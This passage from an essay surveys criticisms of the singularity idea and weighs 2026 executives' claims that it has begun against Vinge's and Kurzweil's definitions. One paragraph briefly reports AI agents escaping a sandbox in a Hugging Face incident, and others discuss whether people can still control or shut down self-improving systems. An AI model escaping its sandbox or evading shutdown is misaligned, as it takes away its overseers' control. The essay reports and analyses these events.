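The oldest criticism is that the singularity is a religious idea presented in technical terms. The novelist Ken MacLeod popularised the joke that it is "the rapture for nerds", and the science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was a religious rather than a scientific vision. Critics can point to More's 1994 statement that the need for transcendence was "deeply built into humanity", and to Kurzweil's hope of recreating his dead father from letters, DNA and memories. Vinge noticed the resemblance himself, and in the afterword to a 1986 novel he called it an ironic accident that objective evidence for the singularity was arriving at the same time as the religious excitement about the year 2000.

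Kurzweil replies that his forecasts come from data on computing. This is fair as far as it goes, because people's reasons for wanting to believe something do not show whether it is true. A better test is how believers treat evidence against their view. Kurzweil kept his dates after the decline in computing prices had slipped years behind his curve, which looks a little like faith, but Vinge published a list of ways he might be wrong.

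Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more political argument in 2024 about seven overlapping movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, effective altruism (which seeks the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funders and ideals, and that their hope of creating superior "posthuman" beings descends from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, this ideology drives the race to build AGI, which harms people now while its leaders promise a utopia later. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose.

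James Hughes, a sociologist who heads the think tank IEET, and Eli Sennesh had already objected to the label in 2023, arguing that it treated a varied and quarrelsome set of groups as something like a conspiracy. The careers of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thiel support Gebru and Torres's claim that the groups share members and funders. The history gives much weaker support to the idea of a single ideology behind AGI, since Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop its development. Gebru and Torres's point about testing does not depend on the history, and it remains a serious problem for companies that sell one model for every purpose.

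Becker thinks the real appeal of the singularity is the promise that one sufficiently clever program could settle every problem of politics and economics. He also attacks Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. For thousands of years, nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the record in turn, until three Apollo 10 astronauts reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969, a record that still stood when Becker wrote. This is a good counterexample because no better technology arrived to continue the series of S-curves.

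Becker concludes that returns on research are diminishing, not accelerating. His best evidence comes from economists at Stanford and MIT, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

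Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find but argues that AI will increase the supply of researchers. In *Import AI 480* and earlier issues of his newsletter, he expects people to direct thousands of AI scientists each. Taken literally, a thousandfold rise in research effort is ten doublings, or 130 years of growth at Becker's rate. Clark's argument is strong if AI systems really can replace researchers, but he warns of a shortage of laboratories and equipment to test their ideas. Becker's other forecasts have held up poorly. He relied on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long slump in progress, might be close, but none came.

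In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to be set by how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, whether or not superintelligence is coming.

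Their argument is most convincing where someone has to approve or reorganise something before AI can have an effect, as in hospitals, courts and most companies. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes a similar point about daily life. Their argument is less convincing where AI can act without waiting for institutions. Attackers can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without its approval, and a laboratory can use AI to improve its own models while few people outside change their habits.

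### Declaring that the singularity has begun

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He thought superintelligence was close but that life so far was less strange than one might expect. He forecast that AI would work out new insights in 2026 and that robots might do useful work in the physical world in 2027. AI has since produced major new results in mathematics, so he was right about 2026. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed that the change would be gentle, objecting that Altman was reassuring people when the default outcome was plainly not fine.

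Musk declared in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". In May, Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was in its "foothills". He told Albergotti (2026) of Semafor that by "foothills" he meant the present era, and pointed to agents and coding tools that had begun to work properly. At Stanford in June, he made the claim more cautiously, predicting that in ten years people would look back and realise that they had been in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

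In July, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, replied that escaping a sandbox was only part of reaching the singularity. He said the agents had not set their own goals or been able to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

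The founders of the payments company Stripe (2026) told investors in August that they had decided the singularity began on 1 January and were running the company on that basis. They called the term "fuzzy" and said they meant a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year and that the number of companies incorporated through one of its products more than doubled. American census data show a 20 per cent jump in one-person firms since 2025, but little change in the number of larger new ones.

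Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* mocked the letter for offering so little evidence. The figures do suggest that AI lets people start businesses alone. But useful technologies ordinarily bring a wave of new firms, and Stripe's founders conceded that innovative businesses are more likely to become customers.

Clark made the most careful case, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in October. One of his examples was a test in which physicists wrote fifty unpublished theoretical physics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the physicists examined its supposed mistakes, they found errors in several of their own answers, and its score rose to 98 per cent.

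Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, a definition that has the advantage of being checkable. He offered the AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as a taste of this. But Scott Aaronson reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October, which addressed more than 370 open problems, fit Clark's definition better because mathematicians may need years to work through them.

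Clark also described an Anthropic scenario, under conditions he called "singularity-esque", in which American output rises from about $31 trillion today to $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of roughly 9 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. At that rate the economy would double about every eight years, compared with every two weeks in Hanson's extrapolation.

The sceptics had different reasons for disagreeing. Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticised Kurzweil's theory of mind, complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", The Week reported. He added that people could still switch the systems off and that no such moment would come this decade. His complaint was fair in August, before Clark's lecture, but his forecast is much less secure. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". About a month later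 he said that AGI had arrived, so his objection was evidently not that machines remain far from human ability.

Bostrom thought AI was showing the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves. But he pointed out that models do not keep learning on the job, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

### Do the declarations fit the definitions?

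The table sets the main conditions in Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts against the position in December 2026.

| Condition | Whose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass human intelligence | Vinge | Met in some intellectual work, such as parts of mathematics, but not in general |
| Those machines drive progress and create still smarter ones, ever faster | Vinge | Partly met, since AI speeds up AI research but people still direct it |
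| Old ways of understanding the world stop working, and people lose control | Vinge | Beginning in mathematics, but not met for society as a whole |
| Rapid change transforms human life irreversibly | Kurzweil | Beginning in a few professions |
| People merge with their machines | Kurzweil | Not met |
| Each year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains | Kurzweil | Not met, by a very large margin |

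The gap in general ability shows up in some surprisingly simple tasks. Clark describes Realtime-Bench, a set of games and web tasks in which the situation keeps changing while the model thinks, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at real-world speed but succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. When the researchers paused the tasks while models were thinking, the best models succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The models fail here mostly because they are slow, which engineers may well fix, but Vinge's superhuman minds were supposed to think much faster than people.

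People also remain involved in improving AI. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the systems are not yet good enough at judging their own results. Clark expects people to stay in charge too, with every human scientist becoming more powerful by supervising AI scientists. Vinge, whom Clark quoted in his lecture, expected by contrast that the machines would not be anyone's tools.

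Kurzweil's conditions are further away. A hundred million chips like Nvidia's H100 would perform about 10²³ operations a second. That is a thousandth of his figure for all human brains, and his threshold for the singularity is a billion times his figure for all human brains. Direct links between brains and computers are still mainly for patients. Kurzweil said, in a statement that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed in November, that putting language and purpose inside a machine was already a way for people to expand who they are. If that counts as merging, the condition is already met, but the invention of writing would arguably have met it too. His 2024 book requires much more, with people's brains connected to computers in the cloud.

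Bostrom raised the possibility that people could pass the point of no return while life still seems normal, just as someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon. If so, Altman's 2025 claim that we are past the event horizon could be true, and listing abilities that AI still lacks would not refute it. But in 2026 Altman supported Amodei's call to slow AI down. If the companies can still do that, they have not yet crossed the event horizon, because nothing can come back across one.
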